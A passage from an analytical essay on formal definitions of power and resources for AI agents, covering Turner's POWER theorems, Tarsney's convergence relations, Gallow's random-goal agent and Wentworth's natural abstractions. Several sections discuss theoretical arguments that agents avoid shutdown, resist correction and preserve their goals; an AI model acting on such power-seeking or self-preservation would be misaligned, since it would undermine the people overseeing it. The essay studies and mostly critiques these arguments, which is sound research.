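They assume that goals assign rewards to states, so they don't cover an agent that dislikes the act of turning right unless we add states that record how it got where it is. The vote also counts every rearrangement equally, although some may be likelier than others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Designers, for example, try to choose good reward functions. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being off, 2 to the low and high states on the left, and 1 to those on the right. It will switch itself off, and we learn little about what it will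 do from the fact that most rearrangements of its rewards would keep it running.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. They require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and irregular random effects can prevent an exact match. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

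An agent with a typical goal needn't take the action that leads to more POWER, either. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of ⅔. From the northern state, the agent can reach every long-run outcome available from the other state, and others too. Yet going north is optimal with probability ⅓ and going north-east with probability ⅔, because the northern state is a detour for most goals. The example shows that optimal agents don't seek POWER by definition, but also that we can't predict an agent's route just by finding the state with the most POWER.

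### Agents that don't optimize

Hardly any real system computes an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument requires only a decision procedure that someone can redirect from one set of outcomes to another by changing a setting.

The first example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he ends up with either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two of them make death the best outcome, and the other four make him go right.

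In the general version, $\theta$ stands for any setting we can change, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement turns every $\theta$ that makes $A$ likelier than $B$ into one that makes $B$ likelier than $A$. If $n$ different rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2. The procedure can be very simple. One that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not.

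Turner and Tadepalli then apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. They consider training procedures that reward the agent according to the items it holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward cannot send it to another. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can probably find its way around the whole level, so changing the reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that the agents they produce will seek power more often.

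Turner has become more cautious about what such results imply for trained systems. In his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that most agent goals conflict with ours, and that his theorems suggest an agent would very probably resist correction. But he and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to their paper that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent wants. Rewards change a network during training, but the network won't necessarily pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since said that he was wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, and that the theorems are informative about goals a system represents internally. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that there is no good evidence or argument that future language models will threaten humanity's existence on their own, "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task", but he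 worries about people turning such models into agents and giving them large projects.

### Flags in three colours

So far, all flags have counted as the same. Suppose the owner could always make them in red, green or blue, using one unit of paint in each case, but the analyst hadn't recorded the colours. If two bundles now count as different whenever they contain different numbers of red, green or blue flags, there are 1,666 bundles. The number she loses with each unit changes too:

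| Colours recorded | Bundles | Lost with one energy | Lost with one paint | Lost with one timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 41 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 686 | 141 | 126 | 35 |
| 3 | 1,666 | 371 | 441 | 70 |

Energy still ranks first with two colours, but paint overtakes it with three. Five flags can be any of 21 mixtures of three colours, so each of the 21 bundles that the owner used to lose with a unit of paint now comes in 21 versions, and losing that unit removes 441 bundles.

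The other results also change. Swapping one unit of energy for two of paint previously shrank the owner's option set, but now enlarges it from 1,666 bundles to 1,791. In the vote on which unit to give up, 315 bundles remain available only if she keeps the paint and 245 only if she keeps the energy, so paint wins. A coarser description could remove the ranking altogether. If the analyst recorded only which kinds of product the owner had made, there would be eight outcomes, and she could still reach all eight after losing any single unit.

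Thorstad's Dreamland Problem raises the same problem for the theorem about shutdown. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or the right, and most rearrangements now favour going to Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same. Thorstad answers that this reply gives up the way of counting that the shutdown result depends on.

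Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar reversal themselves. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. Four of the five possible first actions avoid the ladder, so if the outcomes are those actions, most settings of a procedure that is retargetable over them lead to death. If the outcomes are instead the situations the player can end up in later, most of them require it to survive, so most reward functions lead it to climb down the ladder.

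We can go further and let every state include a record of all the buttons the agent has pressed, which it can still press when it is off. Every state then leads to an equally large tree of possible records. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across these states, all of them have the same POWER, so the agent loses no POWER by switching off.

Definitions based on options therefore do well on most of the tests. They can exclude things and rank trade-offs, and their results stay the same when the situations are renumbered. They also support predictions, at least for an agent whose goal is equally likely to be any of its rearrangements. The definition of POWER explicitly specifies a distribution over goals and a discount rate, and the definition of empowerment specifies a horizon. But the results change with how finely we describe outcomes, so part of what seemed to come from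 the environment comes from that description. For example, an analyst who records the colours of flags but not the finish of chairs favours paint, even if she has never thought about what anyone wants.

### Are some descriptions privileged?

The best reply is that some descriptions fit the world better than others. If the owner really can choose among three colours, the count that ignored them was wrong, and paint was the greater resource. The record of button presses is different, because a machine that is off can't press anything. Perhaps physics determines which differences an agent can produce and detect, and we should count only those. Empowerment already does something like this, since a difference that no action can reliably produce adds nothing to the channel's capacity.

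This reply deals with the more artificial examples without referring to goals, but agents control far more differences than anyone cares about. If the owner can finish a chair in four ways and a flag in only one, losing a unit of timber rules out 1,260 bundles and losing a unit of energy rules out 1,176, so timber ranks first. She could also carve each chair leg to a slightly different length. A count of everything she can control would favour whichever material can be varied in the most ways, even if every buyer thought the chairs identical.

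A defender can appeal instead to the agent's own model of the world. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue internal goals over its model of its environment, in which case the outcomes that matter are the ones the model distinguishes. A chess program's model doesn't represent the grain of the wooden board, so we needn't count differences in grain as different outcomes. I think this is the stronger version of the reply, because we might learn what a system can represent without learning its goals. But the model is part of the agent, so an analyst given only ten thousand numbered situations doesn't have it. The model may also depend on goals, since a system that learns it while training for particular tasks is likely to keep the distinctions that helped with those tasks.

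## Ranking positions when the goal is unknown

Counting an agent's options requires first deciding which outcomes are different and how much each one counts. Tarsney instead compares whole sets of lotteries. He accepts a ranking of positions only if it predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose, however likely the various goals are. POWER ranks every position by averaging over one particular distribution of goals. Tarsney's stricter standard helps show how much we can infer from the environment's structure before we have to assume something about what agents want.

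### Agents with random goals

Suppose an agent assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each of a finite list of at least three outcomes. To represent an observer's ignorance, Tarsney treats the utility function as a random draw from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is *symmetric*, meaning that any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same utilities rearranged among the outcomes. It is *regular*, meaning that every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. It is *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, because an agent that did would in effect have no goals.

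A *random agent* maximizes the expected value of such a utility function and breaks ties at random. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent or evenly spread. Most outcomes may be nearly worthless to the agent, or nearly perfect, as long as the observer can't tell in advance which ones.

Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, A and B, and some relation ranks A above B. The relation is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose A, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses A with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every such pair and under every distribution with the three properties.

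### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney defines four relations between positions, all based on the idea that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

| Relation | A ranks above B when | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | everything B offers lies in the interior of what A offers | Absolute |
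| Permuted inclusion | A offers everything in a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies in the interior of what A offers | Strict |

Suppose the workshop owner has only enough energy left for one product. She puts that energy into a machine that makes a chair, a unit of heat or a flag, each with probability ⅓. We can draw any lottery over the three products as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for getting one of the products for certain. The lotteries available from a position form a region of the triangle.

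Suppose she can add a switch that stops the machine from making flags, so that a chair and heat each have probability ½. She can also leave the switch off, so she gains lotteries and loses none, which is inclusion. She will use the switch if the average of her utilities for a chair and heat is higher than her utility for a flag. If the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens half the time. Otherwise she doesn't care whether she has the switch and tosses a coin, so overall she takes it with probability ¾.

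By Proposition 1, inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose A offers every lottery that B does and at least one more. An agent can randomize between any two lotteries at B, so B's lotteries form a convex region, and a straight boundary separates that region from the extra lottery. A utility function that increases across the boundary towards the extra lottery ranks it above everything B offers. All sufficiently similar utility functions do too, so by regularity the agent has one of them with positive probability. B is never better than A under any utility function, so at worst the agent is indifferent and tosses a coin.

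To illustrate interiority, suppose the machine instead has a dial that the owner can set to any of the three products. The chosen product then has probability ⅗, and each of the others has ⅕. A better dial gives the chosen product ⅘ and each of the others ⅒. By randomizing between settings, the owner can use the ordinary dial to get any lottery in which every product has a probability of at least ⅕. The better dial lowers this minimum to ⅒, so with it she can take any lottery the ordinary dial offers and shift some probability from any product to any other.

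Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent's favourite lottery at B lies in the interior of what A offers, so A also offers a lottery that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers that lottery unless it values all outcomes equally, which happens with probability zero.

Tarsney argues that these two relations cover several goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have gotten by surviving and doing nothing. An agent can ignore free information, so it loses no lotteries by receiving it. He is less confident about resources. Money, energy or computing power would increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority if they made it better at pursuing any end at all, but he admits that this assumption is quite an idealization.

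The original workshop, with its 231 bundles, supports his caution. One more unit of energy, one more of paint or two more of timber would each add bundles without removing any, so each gives the owner more power by inclusion. But none of the three gives more power by interiority, because for each one, some single-minded owner has no use for it. Inclusion therefore identifies all three as resources but doesn't rank them against one another.

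### Relabelling the outcomes

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think that controlling chairs is more useful to the agent than controlling flags. Tarsney's other two relations therefore allow us to relabel the outcomes before comparing positions, so we can rank many positions that offer different things.

Proposition 3 is that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse, so the agent is at least as likely to prefer the enlarged copy to the original set as the other way round.

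The higher-ranked option may not be *more* likely to win. Suppose machine B gives a chair with probability ½, heat with ⅓ and a flag with ⅙. Machine A has two settings. The first gives a chair, heat and a flag with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙, and the second gives them with probabilities ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Swapping the labels "chair" and "heat" turns B's probabilities into those of A's first setting, so A ranks higher because it also has a second setting. But everyone who prefers chairs to heat chooses B, and everyone who prefers heat to chairs chooses A. The second setting helps only people who would choose A without it, so it doesn't make A more likely to win.

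Permuted interiority prevents this. By Proposition 4, it is strictly but not absolutely convergent. We can gradually blend a utility function that prefers B to its relabelled copy into one that prefers the copy. At some point the blend values B and the copy equally. Since the copy lies in the interior of what A offers, A is better than both at that point. A is still the best of the three if we move the blend slightly back towards preferring B. Some agents who prefer B to the copy therefore prefer A to B, which breaks the tie in A's favour. The convergence isn't absolute because A's range of options may centre on outcomes that a particular agent doesn't want. For example, a machine that nearly always makes chairs, with odds that the owner can adjust slightly in every direction, may rank above one that gives a flag with a fixed probability of ⅘, but someone who wants a flag will choose the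 second machine.

Both interiority relations depend on how we describe outcomes. Suppose each outcome also records whether a distant star explodes, and no setting of either dial changes the probability of that. There are now six outcomes, and the lotteries the owner can reach form a flat sheet in a space with more dimensions, so they have no interior. The better dial therefore no longer ranks above the ordinary one by interiority, although it still does by inclusion. The result is correct, because an owner who cared only about the star would be indifferent between the dials. But the strongest of the four predictions therefore requires a list of outcomes that leaves out everything the agent can't affect.

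### Ruling out the worst or favouring the best

None of these relations ranks every pair of positions. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent, even weakly, under his three assumptions about goals. One such ranking he considers gives each position a single number, found by taking the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes and averaging these probabilities.

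His proof compares a position that lets the agent rule out an outcome with one that lets it favour an outcome. With three outcomes, we can use the ordinary dial for favouring, since it gives the chosen product probability ⅗ and the others ⅕ each. For ruling out, suppose the owner instead has a blocker, which stops the machine from making any one product she names and gives the other two probability ½ each. The sets of lotteries that the dial and the blocker offer overlap, but neither contains the other. Relabelling the products doesn't change this, because both devices treat all three alike.

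| Owner | Utilities | With the blocker | With the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An owner who is happy with two of the products wants to rule out the third, so she chooses the blocker. An owner who likes only one product chooses the dial. A regular distribution can't produce only one of these kinds of owner, but it can come as close to that as we like. So whichever device a complete ranking puts first, there is a regular distribution under which most owners choose the other.

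We can also work out what intermediate owners would do. Adding a constant to all three utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes none of the owner's choices, so we can set her best product to 1, her worst to 0 and the middle one to $m$. She prefers the blocker when

$$\frac{1+m}{2} > \frac{3}{5}+\frac{m}{5}, \qquad \text{that is, when } m > \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the original utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two-thirds of owners choose the blocker. If we cube each random number before using it as a utility, owners rate most products poorly, and only about 43% choose the blocker. Both ways of generating utilities satisfy Tarsney's assumptions. His averaging measure gives the blocker about 0.69 and the dial 0.65 in both cases, so it ranks the blocker higher even when most owners would not choose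 it.

An analyst with only a table of situations and moves couldn't say which device agents will tend to acquire. She would also need to know whether the agents are mostly easy or hard to please. She already knows everything about the machine and the two devices, and nobody disputes which outcomes are different, so finding the right description of the world wouldn't help her, though it might have settled whether to count flags of different colours separately. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that comes only from conceptual analysis, with no reference to how agents get their goals, must either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

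A definition of resources can be useful even if it leaves some positions unranked. How useful it is depends on how often agents face choices that it does rank. The analyst could also fill the gaps by assuming something about agents' goals. The assumption needn't be detailed, and in the example, knowing roughly how agents value their second-best product would be enough. But she couldn't find this in her table, because it is a fact about the agents.

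### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could come close to controlling everything. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than this, so every one ranks it at least as high as any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

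The gap in the ranking closes as the dial improves. If the dial gave the chosen product a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05, the owner would prefer it to the blocker unless $m$ was above about 0.89. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, that threshold would rise to about 0.98. The few owners who would still choose the blocker like their two best products almost equally.

An analyst can therefore predict more about an agent that has a good chance of near-total control. Tarsney thinks the analyst can predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are far from having such control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Absolute power also doesn't always involve taking anything from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings any other suggested,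 so each has absolute power over the pizza. The exception also concerns positions as a whole, so it doesn't tell the analyst which materials or devices would lead to them.

### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow also starts from random goals, but makes different assumptions. His agent, a superintelligence called Sia, assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

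Assuming both balance around the average and independence is more restrictive than it looks. For the three products, the two assumptions together make any set of utilities as likely as its mirror image around the average, so $m$ is as likely to be above ½ as below it. This excludes populations in which most agents are hard to please. The owner prefers the blocker whenever $m$ is above ⅓, so she chooses it at least half the time, but this result depends on the assumptions about goals and couldn't be derived from facts about the machine alone.

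Gallow mostly considers grand-world decisions, in which every outcome includes the choice that led to it. When Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is taking a resource and the other is leaving it alone. A bias can appear when there are three or more acts. If each number comes from the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, which Gallow measures by

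$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if she performs act $A$. This equals 1 if the act has a certain result and ½ if it could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages many independent desires, so it is usually middling. An act with one certain result is more often the best choice, and also more often the worst.

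The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, 33% for the next and 29% for the last. He proves that with $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. No act can have more than a 50% chance, because the best act must beat every rival, and each act has only a 50% chance of beating any given rival.

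Gallow finds larger effects when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days, and until the last day she can either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next one. If her desires for the five prizes all have the same distribution, each is her favourite with probability ⅕, so she waits on the first day with probability ⅘. He concludes that, other things equal, she is biased towards acts that give her more choices later. This holds whether she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it or decides afresh at each stage while anticipating what she will do next.

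The same reasoning makes Sia likely to preserve her desires. In his example, she can keep her desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that will make her choose $a$. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If her desires about the three worlds are identically distributed, there is a two-thirds chance that the best world is one in which she kept her desires.

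Gallow doesn't think any of this establishes that Sia will tend to acquire resources. He sees no reason why acquiring them should generally leave less to chance. Having more choices later also isn't the same as having more resources, or even staying alive. He imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Since playing leads to more choices, a Sia who commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to stop. Getting rid of other agents might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. Finally, the results depend on which decision she faces, and he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions.

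A reader challenged part of this argument in the comments on an online draft of the paper. The reader imagined that Sia acts for a million steps and can either edit the world directly or first gain resources and technology that make her later edits more effective. The reader expected most randomly drawn goals to favour gaining these early. Gallow replied that he saw two competing biases. If an early act leads to more choices, more plans include it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available edits the same. Sia could make a million small edits, or improve her technology first and then make 999,999 edits that are ten times larger. The reader argued that although she may be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans,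 nearly all the *best* plans might still begin with improving technology.

The result in this revised example depends on an assumption about goals. If Sia's desires are independent across complete histories, including what she did at each step, every plan is equally likely to be her favourite. The same number of plans begin with each possible first act, so improving technology has no advantage over other first acts. But the reader had proposed utility functions over the state of the world, drawn from a Gaussian process. These can be smooth, meaning that similar states have similar values. Larger edits would then let Sia move further towards states she likes, and improving technology would probably be worth a step. Technology looks like a resource here because Sia is assumed to care about the state of the world in a fairly regular way. That is reasonable for many agents, but it is an assumption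 about what they want rather than about which plans exist.

### Ranking things by what they can become

Physicists have a way of ranking resources that doesn't mention goals. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) give it a general form in *A mathematical theory of resources*. They start with a list of *free* operations, which an agent can perform as often as it likes and in any combination. One resource ranks at least as high as another, written $a \succeq b$, if free operations can turn $a$ into $b$. The free resources are those that an agent can make from nothing with these operations.

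One example comes from geometry. If people can draw with a compass and straightedge without limit, then a page showing a circle and a square of the same area is a valuable resource. Nobody can produce it from a blank page with these tools, but anyone who has it can construct a square with the same area as any other circle. This is true whether or not anyone wants such a square.

In the workshop, suppose the free operations are the three recipes and throwing things away. Energy then ranks above heat, and a unit of energy with two of timber ranks above a chair. Energy, timber and paint are unranked against one another, because the owner can't turn any of them into another. Now suppose a neighbour always offers two units of paint for one of energy, and we add this trade to the free operations. The owner's original stock ranks above the stock she would have after trading, because she can make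 the trade but can't reverse it. The ranking reflects what she can still do, so it doesn't predict that she will refuse the trade. An owner who wants flags would accept it.

It does support a prediction about which stock she would choose if she could have either. Whatever she could do with the lower-ranked stock, she could also do with the higher-ranked one by converting it first. The higher-ranked stock therefore offers every lottery that the other does, and by Tarsney's Proposition 1 a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. This holds only if converting uses up nothing, including time, and the outcomes don't record whether she converted.

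The list of free operations is an extra input, because a table of situations and moves contains the conversions but doesn't mark any of them as free. Gallow points out that a cost is something you don't want, so assuming that an agent's costs are low assumes something about its desires. Coecke and colleagues offer a way around this, because they want the list to reflect real limits on which operations people can perform without restriction. In the theory of quantum entanglement, for example, two laboratories can do what they like to their own equipment and can telephone each other, but can't send each other quantum particles. In *entangled* states, the two laboratories' systems share correlations that these operations can't create, so those states are resources. We can check which operations the laboratories can repeat without limit, and we needn't ask whether anyone minds performing them.

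Even so, small changes to the list can have large effects. In another quantum theory that Coecke and colleagues describe, experimenters can perform any reversible transformation, discard any system, and draw on an unlimited supply of completely random states. If they also had an unlimited supply of any other state, they could approximate every process, and nothing would be a resource any more.

A costly resource isn't necessarily useful, either. Coecke and colleagues mention nuclear waste, which takes other resources to dispose of. It would count as costly under this definition because nobody can make it from nothing, but we would pay to get rid of it.

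Convertibility also leaves some pairs of resources unranked. Coecke and colleagues give a toy example in which resources are collections of apples and bananas that can only be eaten. Two apples and three bananas rank above one apple, but neither one apple nor one banana ranks above the other. Unranked pairs become more common as the number of foods increases. If two collections of ten foods have independent, random amounts of each, the chance that one contains more of every food than the other is only 1 in 512.

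Entanglement has gaps of the same kind. Michael Nielsen found the exact rule for converting one entangled state into another in *Conditions for a class of entanglement transformations*. In the states he considered, each one has a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If we write the list of state $\psi$ from largest to smallest as $\lambda_1(\psi), \lambda_2(\psi), \dots$, then $\psi$ can become $\phi$ exactly when

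$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i(\psi) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i(\phi) \qquad \text{for every } k.$$

Suppose one state has the list ½, ½, 0 and another has ⅗, ⅕, ⅕. The largest number is smaller in the first list (½ compared with ⅗), but the sum of the two largest is greater (1 compared with ⅘), so neither state can become the other. The blocker and the dial offered these same probabilities, and the same comparison of running totals shows that neither device offers everything the other does.

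In large quantum systems, two states are typically incomparable, meaning neither can be converted into the other. *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (2024) proves Nielsen's conjecture that the probability that one randomly chosen state can be converted into another tends to zero as the systems grow. This result assumes a particular set of free operations, and an environment that allowed more kinds of exchange would have fewer incomparable pairs.

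We can always assign numbers to resources so that if $a$ can become $b$, then $a$'s number is at least as high as $b$'s. Coecke and colleagues call such an assignment a *monotone* and compare it to a consistent set of market prices. For apples and bananas, we can choose any two non-negative prices and add up the value of each collection. If apples cost three and bananas one, an apple is worth more than two bananas. If we swap the prices, an apple is worth less than one banana. Both sets of prices agree with everything we know about which collections can become which others, so we would need some other reason to choose between them.

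## Defining resources by what matters at a distance and to other plans

Counting options was difficult because the analyst had to decide which details to record, such as the colours of flags. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that most details can be left out without the analyst having to choose, because they make no difference far away. Anything more than a few microns from a transistor on a computer chip responds only to whether the transistor is on or off, not to its exact voltage. The gravitational pull between distant stars depends on their masses, momentum and positions, not on how the plasma inside them moves. Wentworth writes $f(X)$ for the information about a thing $X$ that still matters at a distance, and calls it a summary.

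An agent whose goals don't involve anything near $X$ has no reason to care about any feature of $X$ except $f(X)$. It might change a voltage to switch a transistor on, but it is indifferent between two voltages that both count as on. Wentworth infers that agents with different distant goals will compete to control $f(X)$.

Something that agents compete to control needn't be a resource, though. Two people who share an office don't care where each air molecule is, so they argue only about the temperature, which one wants higher and the other lower. People usually say that resources widen the range of actions open to an agent. Wentworth connects summaries to resources by restating this idea in terms of distance in time. In his version, the actions open to an agent in the far future depend mainly on the resources it acquires and hardly at all on its other present choices, so resources are the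 summary of the present that determines which actions will be open to it then.

### Positions and stockpiles

Wentworth's example is a strategy game such as StarCraft, in which players gather materials and build armies on a map of limited size. Given enough time, a player can move her units anywhere, so their current positions don't affect her long-term options. She can also tear down a building and rebuild it elsewhere, or replace a lost unit. Both use up resources, so the lasting effect is a smaller stockpile.

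We can check this with a smaller game, invented here for illustration. One unit stands on a row of ten squares, and the player has up to nine pieces of ore. Each turn she can move the unit one square or leave it, and she can also spend one piece of ore or keep it. Suppose she starts with five pieces. If the unit starts at the left end, after two turns she can have it on any of the first three squares with three, four or five pieces left, nine situations in all. If it starts at the right end, she can reach nine entirely different ones. After nine turns the starting square no longer matters, because she can reach the same 60 situations from either end. If she started with six pieces, she could reach 70.

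Wentworth sketches a formal version for Markov decision processes, in which two states have the same summary if they have the same long-run action space. For a world without chance, we can write $O_t(x)$ for the set of states that the agent can reach from $x$ in exactly $t$ steps, and require

$$f(x) = f(y) \iff O_t(x) = O_t(y) \text{ for all sufficiently large } t.$$

An analyst could compute this from a table of numbered situations and moves. In the small game, her 100 situations would fall into ten groups, one for each amount of ore. She could also order the groups, since a player with more ore can reach everything that a player with less can. She would find the ore without a column labelled "ore" or any knowledge of what the player wants. This improves on the work of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who had to supply their list of resources by hand.

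The method does less well in the workshop, where differences between situations don't fade over time. The owner can't unmake a chair, so each of her 231 situations leaves her with a different set of reachable bundles, and the summary is the whole state. If we ignore what she has already made and count only what she could still make, the 41 situations in which she has run out of energy merge into one. So the answer still depends on how we describe outcomes.

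Permanent but trivial changes cause a similar problem. Suppose the unit in the small game can carve its name on a rock, and nobody can remove the carving. A player with a blank rock can reach every situation that a player with a carved one can, and others too, so the blank rock counts as a resource. We would normally exclude it because hardly anyone cares about the carving, but that reason depends on what people want.

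### Does the world have such summaries?

In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that we can divide our world into chunks whose distant effects take only a few numbers to describe. Wentworth points out that this might not have been true. In a universe that worked like a cryptographic hash function, which thoroughly scrambles its input, predicting anything would require nearly perfect knowledge of everything.

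Chaos is consistent with this. In billiards, each collision can magnify a small error about thirtyfold, so seven collisions can magnify it about 22 billion times. A ball's exact starting point affects where the balls end up, but a player can't use it to steer them because many other details that nobody can measure affect the outcome too.

Another of Wentworth's essays, *The Telephone Theorem*, gives a mathematical reason to expect summaries. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message can shrink at each step but can't grow or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each player must pass on almost all the information that is left. In the long run, only quantities that stay the same from one step to the next can carry information. For a gas in a sealed box, these include the energy, the number of molecules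 and the volume.

Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, states the central step for random variables with finitely many values. If $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2$ is a Markov chain, $M_2$ keeps all of $M_1$'s information about $M_0$ exactly when

$$P(M_0 \mid m_1) = P(M_0 \mid m_2)$$

for all values $m_1$ and $m_2$ that can occur together. A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics close to tautological, and had no idea how one would find the conserved quantities in a general system. An analyst looking for resources would need exactly that.

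The gas also shows that a lasting quantity needn't be useful. Its total energy stays constant, but if the gas has the same temperature and pressure as its surroundings, nobody can get any work out of it. The resource Omohundro listed is *free* energy, which agents use up.

Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something stronger about when two observers must arrive at the same summary. Suppose that both make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. A variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

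$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition means that $\Lambda$ accounts for all the information the two parts carry about each other. The second means that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. If one observer's variable meets both conditions, we can work it out from any variable the other observer could use to explain the connection. Only variables that meet both conditions have this guarantee. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. Two analysts who describe a world differently would therefore agree on its natural latents, as long as they agree on how to divide it into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

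Natural latents don't always exist, but Wentworth and Lorell expect one in any Markov chain whose state has a part that almost never changes and a part that soon becomes independent of its starting value. If the unit in the small game moves at random and nobody touches the ore, the amount of ore is a natural latent between now and much later. Once the player starts spending ore, the amount stops being a natural latent, because we can't work out the original amount from the later state. A player who later has three pieces might have started with five or with nine.

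The theorem is about probabilities, and the environment's structure alone doesn't determine how likely the player is to spend her ore. To turn a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, we must specify the agent's policy, which usually depends on what the agent wants. Wentworth's definition in terms of the action space doesn't need a policy, because it considers everything the agent could do, but it then has the problem of the blank rock.

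### Agents that care about nearby things

The argument also assumes that agents' goals don't concern nearby detail. In the small game, whether this holds depends partly on how patient the agent is. With a discount rate of ½, only 0.2% of the weight an agent gives to future rewards falls after the ninth turn, so its unit's current position may matter a great deal to it. With a discount rate of 0.99, 91% of the weight falls after that turn.

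A patient agent can still value something for more than the resources needed to replace it. In Wentworth's strategy game, losing a soldier amounts to losing the resources needed to train another. A player who was fond of that particular soldier would disagree, however far ahead she looked, because no amount of ore would bring him back. People care about many things this way, including their homes and one another. Turner is more pessimistic in a reply to Wentworth, writing that most reward functions that depend on what an agent senses don't distinguish a future in which the agent has power and humans flourish from one in which it has power and humans perish.

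The definition therefore still depends on assumptions about goals, though less than POWER does. It requires excluding some goals, but not assigning a probability to each. For every remaining goal, it firmly predicts that the agent will be indifferent between states with the same summary. But we also want to know what the agent will pursue. An agent loses nothing by choosing a summary that includes another, but if neither includes the other, we have the same problem as with the blocker and the dial.

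Turner welcomed Wentworth's argument for adding that resource-seeking agents care about a summary only so far as it affects their long-term options. He defines a resource as something that tends to increase POWER. Wentworth had likewise expected POWER to rise as the long-run action space grows. Turner's definition can rank any two summaries, but only given a distribution of goals.

### Subgoals in a restaurant

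Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, consider how subgoals within a single plan constrain each other. They imagine someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake and doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. She has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal, but it would matter if she broke the eggs in her rush to the shop, because she needs them for the cake. A subgoal therefore carries unstated constraints against spoiling the other subgoals of the same plan.

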